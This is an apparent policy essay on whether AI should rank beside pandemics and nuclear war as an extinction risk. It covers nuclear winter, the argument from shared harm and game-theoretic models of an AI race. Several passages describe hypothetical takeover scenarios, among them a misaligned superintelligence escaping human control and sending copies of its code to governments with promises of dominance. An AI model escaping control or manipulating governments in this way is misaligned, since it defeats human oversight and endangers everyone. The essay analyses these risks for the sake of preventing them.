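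An attacker doesn't have to wait for companies to reorganise, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026). For misuse, they think the important question is whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders. They recommend strengthening the defences of hospitals, schools and power grids and checking orders for synthetic DNA, rather than restricting AI models, because freely available models are only months behind the best ones. Their argument that change will be slow is about the economy, so much of the danger from misuse remains. They also exclude military AI, the most direct link between AI and nuclear war, from their analysis.

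### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Soon after the 2023 statement, the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop discussing an AI doomsday when AI was already causing harm. Its editors compared the talk of extinction to a magician's sleight of hand and argued that it helped technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* similarly accuses wealthy countries of worrying about future suffering while ignoring people whom the AI industry harms now. It questions why existential risk should be considered the most important risk, though it does not dismiss it.

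*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people care less about present harms. The paper reports three online experiments run in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much those outcomes would matter.

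Reading the existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, these readers rated AI's ability to cause immediate harm 0.18 points higher. In the second, they rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The drop did not recur in the third experiment, which had 4,800 people. All groups considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

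Hoes and Gilardi's results are good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to share between dangers. But *Nature*'s editors were also concerned about regulation and investment, and five headlines can't show what years of warnings do to a government's priorities. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, also separates public worry from government policy, and treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulation as an open question. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that ChatGPT explains the surge of investment in AI more simply than fear of extinction does. It concedes that warnings could distract if they concerned only systems that don't yet exist and openly played down current harms. In its 2023 press release, the Center for AI Safety also called for action on the harms that AI was already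 causing, so its warning did not meet those conditions.

The critics disagree about who benefits from the warnings. Marcus thinks a decade of them has made the leading companies richer and more powerful. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the industry has imposed. LeCun, by contrast, told Forlini that the story was the worst marketing campaign imaginable. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he warns that it is harming teenagers' mental health. They could all be partly right, since claims that AI is enormously powerful might impress investors and frighten everyone else. Commercial motives are a reason to discount what company heads say about AI, but they don't explain the concern of Hinton, who left Google to speak openly about the danger.

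### One decisive event or many smaller harms?

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh signed the 2023 statement, but she thinks most discussion of AI catastrophe focuses too much on a sudden takeover. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), she calls this a "decisive" risk, in which one abrupt event causes extinction or permanent decline. In an "accumulative" risk, many smaller harms gradually weaken society until a shock causes a collapse it can't recover from.

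Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of global wealth. Faked videos and personalised propaganda have made people distrust the news and one another, while governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and riots follow. Governments can't cooperate with each other or calm people who no longer believe them, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. None of the earlier harms would have been existential alone.

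Kasirzadeh compares this build-up to greenhouse gas emissions, which each do little harm alone. The 2023 statement names pandemics and nuclear war but not climate change, which resembles accumulative risk more closely than either. If she is right, present harms and existential risk are partly the same subject, and the argument about distraction is much weaker. Governments would also need two kinds of protection, for which she recommends central oversight of the most advanced systems and a network of bodies that watch for accumulating harm in each sector, much as financial regulators watch for threats to the whole banking system.

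One objection is that many civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that today's societies are far more connected, so a local failure can spread worldwide, as Covid-19 did. But connections also let undamaged regions send help, and her scenario doesn't show why recovery would be impossible. The collapse she describes also starts with a very large attack, which would be a disaster even in a healthy society. Her account better supports treating AI as a risk factor than as a separate route to permanent collapse.

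Narayanan and Kapoor agree with her that gradual harms deserve more attention. Unlike her, they expect these harms to come mainly from companies and governments using AI to pursue their own interests, without any major cyberattack. They think the result would be very serious but probably not existential.

### Does the list understate the danger?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares object to the comparison for the opposite reason. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. A nuclear war or a pandemic would probably leave survivors who could rebuild, so in their view listing AI beside them understates its danger. Coxon similarly wrote in September 2026 that no other human activity was as dangerous. Rendall and colleagues argue more narrowly that a race to build superintelligence would bring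 back the dangers of earlier arms races, such as war, and add a new one, the loss of human control.

Marcus credits Yudkowsky and Soares's book with making people take AI risk seriously, but finds its account of how extinction would happen unconvincing. How likely extinction is affects the ranking, because a worse outcome can still be a smaller risk if it is much less likely. Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all 8.3 billion people, and that nuclear war has a 1 in 10 chance of killing a billion. The expected number of deaths is 8.3 million from AI and 100 million from nuclear war. If the chance of extinction from AI were also 1 in 10, its expected toll would be 830 million, making AI the greater risk. Someone who also counts the loss of all future generations might rank AI first even at 1 in 1,000.

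In a 2023 essay for *Time*, Yudkowsky wrote that governments should put preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and should accept some risk of nuclear war to stop large AI training runs. If he has overestimated the danger from AI, following this advice could cause a nuclear war for little benefit.

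## What does the argument from shared harm claim?

Governments would not need to threaten one another over AI if each had its own reasons to avoid the danger. People who make the argument from shared harm believe that each does. The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. The catastrophe would harm every party, including whoever caused it.
2. Each party's conduct changes the probability of the catastrophe.
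3. The parties know both of these things.
4. For each party, the expected loss from taking the risk outweighs the private gain.
5. Each party can be confident that the others will hold back too.
6. Therefore, restraint serves each party's own interest.

Even a government that cared nothing about foreigners could accept the argument from shared harm, which is why it appeals to people who hope that bitter rivals will cooperate.

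Most of the premises are empirical. Evidence could show whether a catastrophe would spare anyone, whether one company's caution makes a difference, what leaders believe, and whether inspectors could catch cheating. But weighing the loss against the gain also takes a value judgement. Two leaders might agree that a project has a 10% chance of killing everyone and still disagree about whether to continue, because one thinks defeat by a rival would be worse. Rendall and colleagues quote a strategy paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

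A few people would welcome a catastrophe, and telling them that nobody would survive gives them no reason to avoid one. In her chapter of *The Era of Global Risk*, edited by Beard, Rees and colleagues (2023), Natalie Jones describes Emile Torres's typology of people who would destroy the world if they could, which includes apocalyptic terrorists, ecoterrorists and rampage shooters.

A party must also consider how much of the danger it can remove. Suppose a company's project adds 0.1 percentage points to a 10% danger that others have created. If the company stops, it gives up its whole profit but removes only about a hundredth of the danger. If a rival would build the same system a month later, stopping removes almost none of it, so each party needs assurance that the others will stop too. Rendall and colleagues also mention the "unilateralist's curse", which means that when any one of several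 actors could cause a disaster alone, the outcome depends on the least cautious of them.

The argument can also fail if people don't recognize the danger. Nobody has experience of superintelligence, so Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss it as science fiction. Developers who take the danger seriously still disagree about what is safe, and a developer that sincerely believes its own system is harmless will see no risk to avoid.

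### Exposure, harm, responsibility and interest

People can all face the same danger without all having a reason to prevent it. Shared exposure means only that the catastrophe could reach everyone. Equal harm means that it would hurt everyone to the same degree, and shared responsibility means that everyone helps to cause it. A shared interest exists if everyone would be better off preventing it, even after counting what they each contribute or give up to do so. Phrases such as "we are all in this together" don't distinguish between these four claims.

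All countries are exposed to climate change, but some are far more responsible for it than others. Jones reports that the United States produced about 25% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions between 1751 and 2017, and the European Union and Britain another 22%. India, Africa and South America produced around 3% each. The harm is also unequal, and the most vulnerable countries tend to be poorer ones that emitted little. Jones cites an estimate that warming has increased global economic inequality by 25% over 50 years, because it raised growth in cool countries and lowered it in warm ones. A cool country that has so far grown faster because of warming has less reason to pay for prevention than a hot one.

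Jones criticises researchers who treat climate change as a "commons" problem, in which many people's small choices add up. Ord, for example, attributes it to the choices of "everyone in the world". Jones argues that this hides who caused the problem and who suffers from it, and so leads to worse solutions. She thinks rich countries damaged trust and delayed action by everyone when they played down their responsibility in climate negotiations. She wants researchers to ask who benefits, who bears the harm and who pays for prevention when they study AI, nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics, as well as climate change.

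The commons model is still useful because it explains why a country that suffers from warming may keep burning coal. But Jones's point about trust matters for the argument from shared harm, because a country that thinks an agreement is unfair is less likely to keep it, and its partners know that.

Her questions also apply to AI. Most countries have a strong interest in preventing a loss of control but almost no influence over how likely it is. The argument has to persuade the few companies and governments that do have influence, which also expect to gain the most from going ahead.

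In a pandemic, some countries are also better protected than others. In his preface to the same book, the astronomer Martin Rees points out that people in the megacities of poorer countries can't isolate themselves from a virus, have little medical care and are less likely to get vaccines. A government that expects to receive the first vaccines has less to fear from the virus. Unequal harm defeats the argument only if one party expects to lose less than it hopes to gain. A country that would lose 2% of its people still has good reason to prevent a pandemic, even if its neighbour would lose 10%.

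### Would a nuclear attacker starve?

Nuclear winter is the closest precedent for the argument. In ordinary deterrence, a country holds back because its enemy would retaliate, so an attacker might hope to destroy the enemy's missiles first. If nuclear winter is real, the attacker would suffer even if its strike prevented any retaliation.

The idea dates from the early 1980s, when Paul Crutzen and John Birks proposed that a nuclear war would start enormous fires whose smoke would severely damage the environment (Toon, Robock and Turco, 2008, *Environmental consequences of nuclear war*). Toon, Turco and others extended this work and predicted worldwide cooling.

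Nuclear explosions set cities alight, and many small fires merge into firestorms. The hot air carries black soot upwards. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay for years. Sunlight heats it, which lifts it higher, and winds spread it around the world. Less sunlight then reaches the ground, so temperatures and rainfall drop and harvests fail. Scientists saw part of this happen on a small scale when sunlight heated the smoke from forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020, and lifted it high into the stratosphere.

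The astronomer Carl Sagan, who helped to develop the theory, argued that the United States would be reluctant to strike at all, because smoke from burning Soviet cities could threaten its survival even if it won the war with little damage at home. *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (Sagan, 1983) begins with quotations that include a 1949 warning about the hydrogen bomb from Robert Oppenheimer and other government advisers. They wrote that the danger to mankind "wholly outweighs any military advantage", an early version of the argument's comparison of loss and gain, but the United States built the bomb anyway.

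Robock and Toon (2012) gave Sagan's idea its name in *Self-assured destruction*, a play on "mutual assured destruction". They warned that an attack by either the United States or Russia could be suicidal. Even a war in which India and Pakistan each exploded 50 Hiroshima-size bombs, about 0.03% of the explosive power in the world's arsenals, could threaten food supplies worldwide. They cited predictions that farm output in parts of the United States and China would fall by about 20% for four years.

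In 2022 climate and crop modellers estimated how many people would have no food at the end of the second year after wars of different sizes:

| War | Weapons | Soot in the stratosphere | Killed by the explosions | Without food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smaller | 100 | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, larger | 500 | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
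| United States, its allies and Russia | 4,400 | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

These estimates assume that countries stop trading food and that people eat half the grain normally fed to livestock. If people ate all the livestock grain, wasted no food and shared it equally around the world, there would be enough for everyone even after the larger war between India and Pakistan. The famine would therefore depend on political decisions as well as the climate.

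The harm would also be uneven, which weakens the argument for some attackers. In one simulated war between India and Pakistan, food production from crops and fish fell by 30% to 86% in the United States, Russia, China and three other nuclear-armed countries far from the equator. In India and Pakistan, smoke reduced it by less than 10%. The smoke would mainly hurt countries outside the war, although the bombs would do terrible damage in India and Pakistan. An American or Russian attacker has more to fear from smoke from its own attack, but only if the attack is large. The United States could still feed itself after some of the smaller wars if it diverted grain from livestock.

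### The dispute over soot

Scientists largely agree that a lot of soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet, but they disagree about how much soot a nuclear war would put there. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict Between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020) compares the work of two groups that studied a war with a hundred Hiroshima-size bombs. One group concluded that the war would cause a nuclear winter, and the other disagreed.

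The second group worked at Los Alamos, a laboratory that designs US nuclear weapons. Robock and others objected that its simulation had too little fuel and too much wind, covered too short a time, and left out the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses into clouds, which can lift smoke higher. In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, the Los Alamos scientists said they had tried a range of fuel loads. They accepted that the effect of clouds needed more research and that their simulation had not produced a firestorm. But they argued that a firestorm was unlikely in the crowded cities of India and Pakistan because most buildings there are concrete.

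Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies usually predict severe cooling, while those at weapons laboratories usually doubt it. He suspects that the laboratories' interest in nuclear weapons affects their judgement, though he says that neither side is politically neutral. But according to the National Security Archive, researchers at Livermore, another weapons laboratory, wrote in a 1983 study that a nuclear exchange could "dramatically affect the atmosphere's temperature". Other scientists can also test the Los Alamos group's claim about concrete and fire, whatever the group's motives.

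The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent review requested by the US Congress, follows the chain from explosion to famine and finds that uncertainty grows at each step. The committee did no modelling of its own and did not estimate the effects of any particular war. It found that knowledge was weakest about how cities burn and how people would react. It judged that plausible wars today are far smaller than those scientists studied in the 1980s. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half the number assumed in the estimate of 5.3 billion people without food. A United Nations panel expects to publish its own study in 2027.

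For a cautious leader, even a 30% chance that a successful first strike would starve the attacker's own population is a powerful reason not to launch one. But a leader who wants to discount the danger can point to the uncertainty. The physicist Edward Teller, a strong supporter of US nuclear superiority, argued that nobody knew enough to say how much a nuclear war would cool the climate, though he did not deny that it might.

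### Did nuclear winter change what leaders did?

The leaders of both superpowers knew of the theory. In a February 1985 clip shown in a Retro Report documentary, Ronald Reagan said scientists were warning of "no victory for anyone because we would wipe out the Earth", and then mentioned nuclear winter by name. The physicist Frank von Hippel says in the same film that Mikhail Gorbachev said he was concerned about it. Robock, Xia and colleagues (2023) go further in an opinion article, *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far*.

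There is less evidence that the theory of nuclear winter changed military plans. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*, a 1985 report found that US planners did not consider how much smoke and dust each target would produce. A review by the GAO, the US Congress's auditing office, found no consensus that policy needed to change. Interest has not recovered since. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024) concluded that the US government had paid little attention to nuclear winter even after studies predicted that regional wars would seriously affect the climate.

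Fear of nuclear winter is hard to separate from fear of retaliation. Reagan and Gorbachev each faced thousands of enemy warheads and had good reason to avoid war even without nuclear winter. The theory of nuclear winter adds the most reason for restraint when a leader believes a first strike would succeed, but no leader is known to have believed this and held back because of the climate.

### Which AI catastrophes would harm whoever caused them?

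Some AI catastrophes would spare or even benefit the people responsible.

| Scenario | Would it harm whoever caused it? | Who might expect to gain or escape? |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AI | Yes | A developer who wrongly believes its system is safe |
| Monopoly of power through obedient AI | No | The ruler and close allies |
| War that AI helps to start | Usually | A state that expects to win, or one that is already losing |
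| Accidental release of an engineered virus | Yes, but unevenly | People with vaccines or good medical care |
| Deliberate release of an engineered virus | Not always | Attackers who have protected themselves or want to die |
| Gradual disempowerment | Perhaps, but late | Owners of AI companies, for years or decades |

A takeover by misaligned AI fits the argument best, because a system that has escaped human control has no reason to spare its makers or their country. Rendall and colleagues therefore argue that no state benefits if a rival loses control of a superintelligence, and that each has a reason to share what it learns about safety. They compare this with the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorization.

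The comparison with warhead locks has a weakness, because a method that makes an AI system follow instructions also makes it more useful to a rival's army, whereas a lock doesn't make a warhead more powerful. Governments may therefore be more willing to share tests that detect dangerous behaviour than methods of this kind.

A superintelligence might also try to divide the people opposing it. Rendall and colleagues cite Lukas Gloor's suggestion that it could send copies of its code to governments with little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world. These governments would be wrong to trust it, but might not find out in time.

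By contrast, obedient AI could give its owner a monopoly of power while everyone else bears the harm. A would-be dictator has a strong reason to make sure the system obeys and no selfish reason to give it up. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, and argued in 2024 that the United States should stay ahead partly for this reason. Rendall and colleagues reply that an American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home, so Americans might lose their freedom because their own country had won the race. Whether the harm is shared therefore depends on whether "party" means a country, its population or the few people who control its AI.

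Progress on safety could weaken the argument. If researchers learned to make AI reliably obedient, they would reduce the danger that rivals share, but they would also make a monopoly of power easier to achieve. Leaders who had cooperated because they feared losing control of AI would then have less reason to keep cooperating.

A war that AI helps to start would usually harm both sides, especially if it became nuclear. They might still fight because they misjudged the outcome. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI capabilities are harder to count than missiles, and that a country might enter a crisis without knowing that secret cyberattacks had weakened it. Both sides could then expect to win. A state that is falling behind might also knowingly choose a dangerous system, such as one that lets AI make launch decisions so that an enemy's first strike could not prevent retaliation. The Soviet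 Union partly did this with its "dead hand" system. If the higher soot estimates are right, a large nuclear war would also starve people in countries that took no part.

How strongly shared harm motivates people to prevent an engineered pandemic depends on how it would start. An accident would probably infect laboratory staff first, so the laboratory and its government have a clear interest in preventing one. A state that released a virus on purpose might vaccinate its own people beforehand. This would be very risky, because the virus could evolve and the vaccination campaign would be hard to hide, but the state might believe that the harm would fall on others. Even the certainty of infection would not deter a terrorist who wants everyone to die.

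In gradual disempowerment, the owners of AI companies could grow richer for decades before they lost control too, if they ever did. An executive who expects to retire before then has little selfish reason to hold back.

The argument from shared harm therefore applies only to scenarios in which the harm is shared. Suppose a government puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, with 4 percentage points from loss of control and 6 from a rival using obedient AI to dominate it. Only the risk of losing control gives the two governments a common reason for restraint. A pause that halved that risk would still look worse than no pause if it let the rival catch up and raised the risk of domination from 6 points to 9, because the total would rise to 11%.

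## Does a shared danger give rivals reason to hold back?

Two governments that both fear an AI catastrophe may still race each other to build superintelligence. Whether they do depends mainly on how bad losing would be for each and how much each would add to the danger by racing. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others do, helps show when fear of a catastrophe is enough to stop a race.

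### A game between two states

Suppose two states, A and B, each choose once between racing to build superintelligence and holding back, without knowing what the other will do. If both hold back, each gets 0. If there is a catastrophe, each loses D. The probability of catastrophe is p₁ if only one state races and p₂ if both do. If there is no catastrophe, a lone racer wins, and two racers are equally likely to win. The winner gains V and its rival loses L.

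The table gives A's expected payoff in each case.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0 | −(1 − p₁)L − p₁D |
| A races | (1 − p₁)V − p₁D | (1 − p₂)(V − L)/2 − p₂D |

In the bottom right cell, the race has a probability of 1 − p₂ of ending without a catastrophe, in which case A is equally likely to gain V or lose L.

If A is sure that B will hold back, racing is a bad choice when (1 − p₁)V − p₁D is below zero. Rearranged, the condition is

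p₁ > V/(V + D).

If winning is worth 10 and a catastrophe means a loss of 100, the threshold is 10/110, or about 9%. If the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000, it drops to about 1%. The loss from defeat, L, does not appear in the condition because a state does not risk defeat while its rival is holding back.

Now suppose that winning has a value of 10, defeat −10 and a catastrophe −100. The result depends on the two risks.

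| p₁ | p₂ | Both hold back | A races alone | A holds back alone | Both race | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 0 | 4.5 | −14.5 | −8 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 15% | 20% | 0 | −6.5 | −23.5 | −20 | Assurance game |
| 15% | 30% | 0 | −6.5 | −23.5 | −30 | Restraint is always best |

With risks of 5% and 8%, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that both hold back. If B holds back, A gets 4.5 by racing and 0 by holding back. If B races, A gets −8 by racing and −14.5 by holding back. The same is true for B, so both race, even though they have taken the danger into account, and each gets −8. Each would gladly sign a treaty to hold back if the other were certain to keep it, but each could then gain 4.5 by breaking it, so the treaty would need a penalty larger than 4.5.

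With risks of 15% and 20%, they are in an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma. Each party prefers to cooperate if it is confident that the other will. A loses 6.5 by racing against a restrained B, so it has no reason to cheat on an agreement that B is keeping. But if B races, A does slightly better by racing too. Let q be the probability, in A's view, that B will hold back. Holding back is the better choice for A if

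−23.5(1 − q) > −6.5q − 20(1 − q),

which is true when q is above 35%. Inspections that left A only fairly confident in B would be enough.

If the risk of catastrophe is 15% when one side races and 30% when both do, A should hold back even if B races. By racing too, A would add 15 percentage points of risk, and avoiding that increase matters more to A than avoiding defeat.

The states may also disagree about the risks. Suppose A believes the first pair of numbers and B believes the second. A will race whatever B does. B expects this and races too, although it believes the race has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe. In this example the less worried state determines the outcome, so persuading one government of the danger achieves little if the other remains unconvinced.

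### Joining a rival's race

When a rival is already racing, a state can only decide whether to add to the danger. If winning is worth as much as defeat costs, joining the race is the better choice when

p₂ − p₁ < (1 − p₁)L/D.

When p₁ is 15%, the right-hand side is 8.5 percentage points, so A joins if the total risk is 20% but not if it is 30%. If the rival's project alone had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, A would still join as long as joining added less than five points to the risk.

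A warning that the race is dangerous may therefore do little to keep a second state out. Evidence that a second racer would greatly increase the danger should be more persuasive. For example, the first racer might skip months of safety tests if it saw a rival close behind. Nobody has measured how much a second racer would add to the danger from superintelligence, although much of the argument for restraint depends on it.

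Some leaders may think defeat as bad as extinction. In the game, this means setting L equal to D. If A holds back while B races, A loses D for certain, because it suffers either a catastrophe or an equally bad defeat. If A races too, its expected payoff is higher than −D by

(1 − p₂)(V + D)/2.

This is positive whenever p₂ is below 100%. With V at 10 and D at 100, a race with a 90% chance of catastrophe is worth −94.5 to A, compared with −100 for holding back. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expresses the same preference.

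When American physicists discussed whether an atomic test could burn up the atmosphere, Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. Katzke and Futerman quote his remark in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) but argue that states can cooperate without being so selfless.

The game supports them in part. Even if defeat is as bad as extinction, A has no reason to race against a restrained rival when p₁ is above 9%, but it needs to be much surer that the rival will hold back. With risks of 15% and 20%, the confidence A requires rises from 35% to 87%. Anything that makes defeat less frightening, such as a credible promise to share the benefits of AI, would lower that figure. Governments that want to prevent a race can therefore convince each other that the danger is real or give each other less reason to fear coming second.

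### What the published models assume

Researchers who have modelled the AI race reach different conclusions, largely because they start from different assumptions. Yet when people debate AI as a contest between rivals, they often call the race a prisoner's dilemma as if this were a fact about the technology.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the earliest of the models compared here. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and the chance of disaster is one minus the winner's safety level. Nobody can choose to leave AI unbuilt.

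"Enmity", e, measures how much the teams mind losing. At 0 they don't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself, the chance of disaster is

1 − μ/(en),

or zero if that is negative. Here n is the number of teams, and μ is larger when skill matters more than cutting corners. With μ and e both at 1, two teams face a 50% chance of disaster and five teams an 80% chance. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces the chance to zero.

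If the same two teams can see each other's skill, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a rival close behind gives up safety to stay ahead. Inspections meant to build trust could therefore add to the danger, since they may also reveal how close the race is. But the teams in the model have no inspection agreement, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest that sharing technology and merging projects would lower the risk by reducing enmity and the number of teams.

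Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) adds a choice of timing to the race, in which states can use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If rivals are very hostile, a state that is behind but still fairly capable may cut corners to catch up. The shared risk then falls if it catches up, so a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader.

Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can backfire by encouraging states to use more dangerous versions of it. A similar problem can arise in the simple game. Suppose safety research cuts the two risks from 15% and 20% to 5% and 8%. Racing is now safer, but the assurance game has become a prisoner's dilemma. If the states had been holding back before, the chance of catastrophe rises from zero to 8%. This is a reason to combine safety research with an agreement.

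Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions people use to justify a race to superintelligence also make it self-defeating. If superintelligence would let one state overpower another's military, the second state has a reason to attack before the first finishes building it. The winner would also risk losing control of the system or falling under a domestic dictator who controlled it. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, or assurance game.

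They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. With these numbers, a state does better by holding back if the chance that its rival will do the same is above about 11%. That supports their claim that verification could be far from perfect, but only because racing alone is worth so little. If a safe win were worth 10, the same as mutual restraint, a payoff of 2 for racing alone would imply an 80% chance of ruin. At the lower risks that many experts estimate, states would need much more confidence that their rivals would hold back.

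In another of their examples, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control. It also expects a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction, so it builds. A treaty would change this decision only if it reduced the chance of China building one to below 10%.

Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections good enough to catch cheating often expose other military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence might be an exception, because a project to build it would need huge data centres that satellites could see and that states could keep apart from their military computers. They acknowledge that better algorithms could weaken this advantage by reducing the computing power required.

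The model in Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, allows for both kinds of game, despite the title. Two countries choose between normal and accelerated development. The first to build AGI receives A, and the second receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a probability x of coming first. Acceleration by either country costs both of them c. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

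(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left-hand side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating while its rival doesn't. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 20%, the gain is 0.3 × 8, or 2.4. A shared cost of 1 then produces a prisoner's dilemma, while a shared cost of 3 produces a coordination game, in which mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable.

This model is pessimistic because it assumes that both countries suffer the full harm c as soon as either accelerates, so the second country adds no risk by joining. Accelerating is then always the best reply to a rival that accelerates, which rules out any case in which a state should hold back whatever its rival does. The result is less convincing if two reckless projects are much more dangerous than one.

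Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until one of them builds AGI. In many repeated games, the threat of later punishment discourages cheating. Here the threat is weaker because AGI ends the game. Steady development must offer enough benefit in the meantime to offset any net gain that cheating would still bring if AGI arrived in the current round. The benefit needed is nine times larger when AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in that round than when it has a 10% chance. If the model is right, countries should find it easier to keep an agreement they make early.

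*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which one state can be ahead of the other. It assumes that a winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a winner that paused for safety has no chance of causing one. Even when both states pause, one eventually wins, so the paper's "moratorium" is more like a delay than a permanent ban.

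Their formulas give thresholds for how bad a catastrophe must be, relative to how good winning is, for states to pause. In a winner-takes-all race between two evenly matched states, with little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, a mutual pause is stable if a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If it is more than 8.9 times as bad, a state should pause even if its rival races. With twice as much uncertainty, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners is less likely to decide the race.

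An uneven race is harder to stop. Suppose the leader would have a 90% chance of winning if both states made the same choice, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good. The leader should pause, but the state behind should race, because cutting corners is its only good chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". If the United States is well ahead, China might therefore be harder to persuade to pause than the usual American debate suggests, even if both governments fear a catastrophe equally.

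Roussel and colleagues conclude that a pause may be closer to serving states' interests than critics think, because concern about AI is growing. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence now, but readers can check the mathematics. The evidence of growing concern is weaker than the mathematics because it consists mostly of open letters, polls, summits and new safety institutes, all of which governments can support while continuing to race.

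| Model | What rivals choose | How bad is defeat, compared with catastrophe? | Does a second racer add risk? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | How much safety to give up | Less bad, or equal at most | Yes | Enmity and extra teams usually raise the danger |
| Stafford and colleagues | When to use the technology, and how safely | Less bad | Yes | Hostile laggards may gamble |
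| Katzke and Futerman | Race or cooperate | Equally bad | Yes | Trust dilemma |
| Abraham and colleagues | Normal or accelerated development | Depends on the numbers | No | Prisoner's dilemma or coordination game |
| Roussel and colleagues | Race or pause | Depends on the numbers | Yes, a little | Four possible outcomes |

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that the outcome depends on the assumptions. His first game ends with the United States and China sabotaging each other. Adding the possibility of sudden "wonder weapons" or preemptive strikes makes the rivalry worse, while adding risks that build up for everyone could make cooperation possible.

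None of these models can show which game governments are playing, because no one knows the true risks or how bad leaders think losing would be. The models are more useful for identifying where people disagree. For example, someone who calls the race a prisoner's dilemma is in effect claiming that a government that raced alone would probably succeed safely and gain a lot, which needs its own evidence.

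### Would winning the race make AI safer?

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner defended racing partly on safety grounds. According to Rendall and colleagues, he argued that the United States could "cash in" some of a "healthy lead", for example by spending extra time on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at the most dangerous stage. The United States could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

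This argument can work in the game. Suppose the United States is far enough ahead to spend six months on safety, and this reduces p₁ from 15% to 7%. That raises the value of racing alone from −6.5 to 2.3, which is more than mutual restraint is worth. Aschenbrenner proposes to use the lead to reduce the danger, so a rebuttal has to show that the lead would be too small or that the winner wouldn't use it for safety, not just that superintelligence is dangerous.

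In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the leader's advantage would be large enough to be decisive. They argue that being one step ahead may not bring a decisive military advantage, even if being fifteen steps ahead would. Rivals could also catch up by stealing a finished model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rate AI companies' security at about level two or three on a five-level scale, on which only level five would stop the most determined attacks by a powerful state. A state that was losing might also turn to sabotage.

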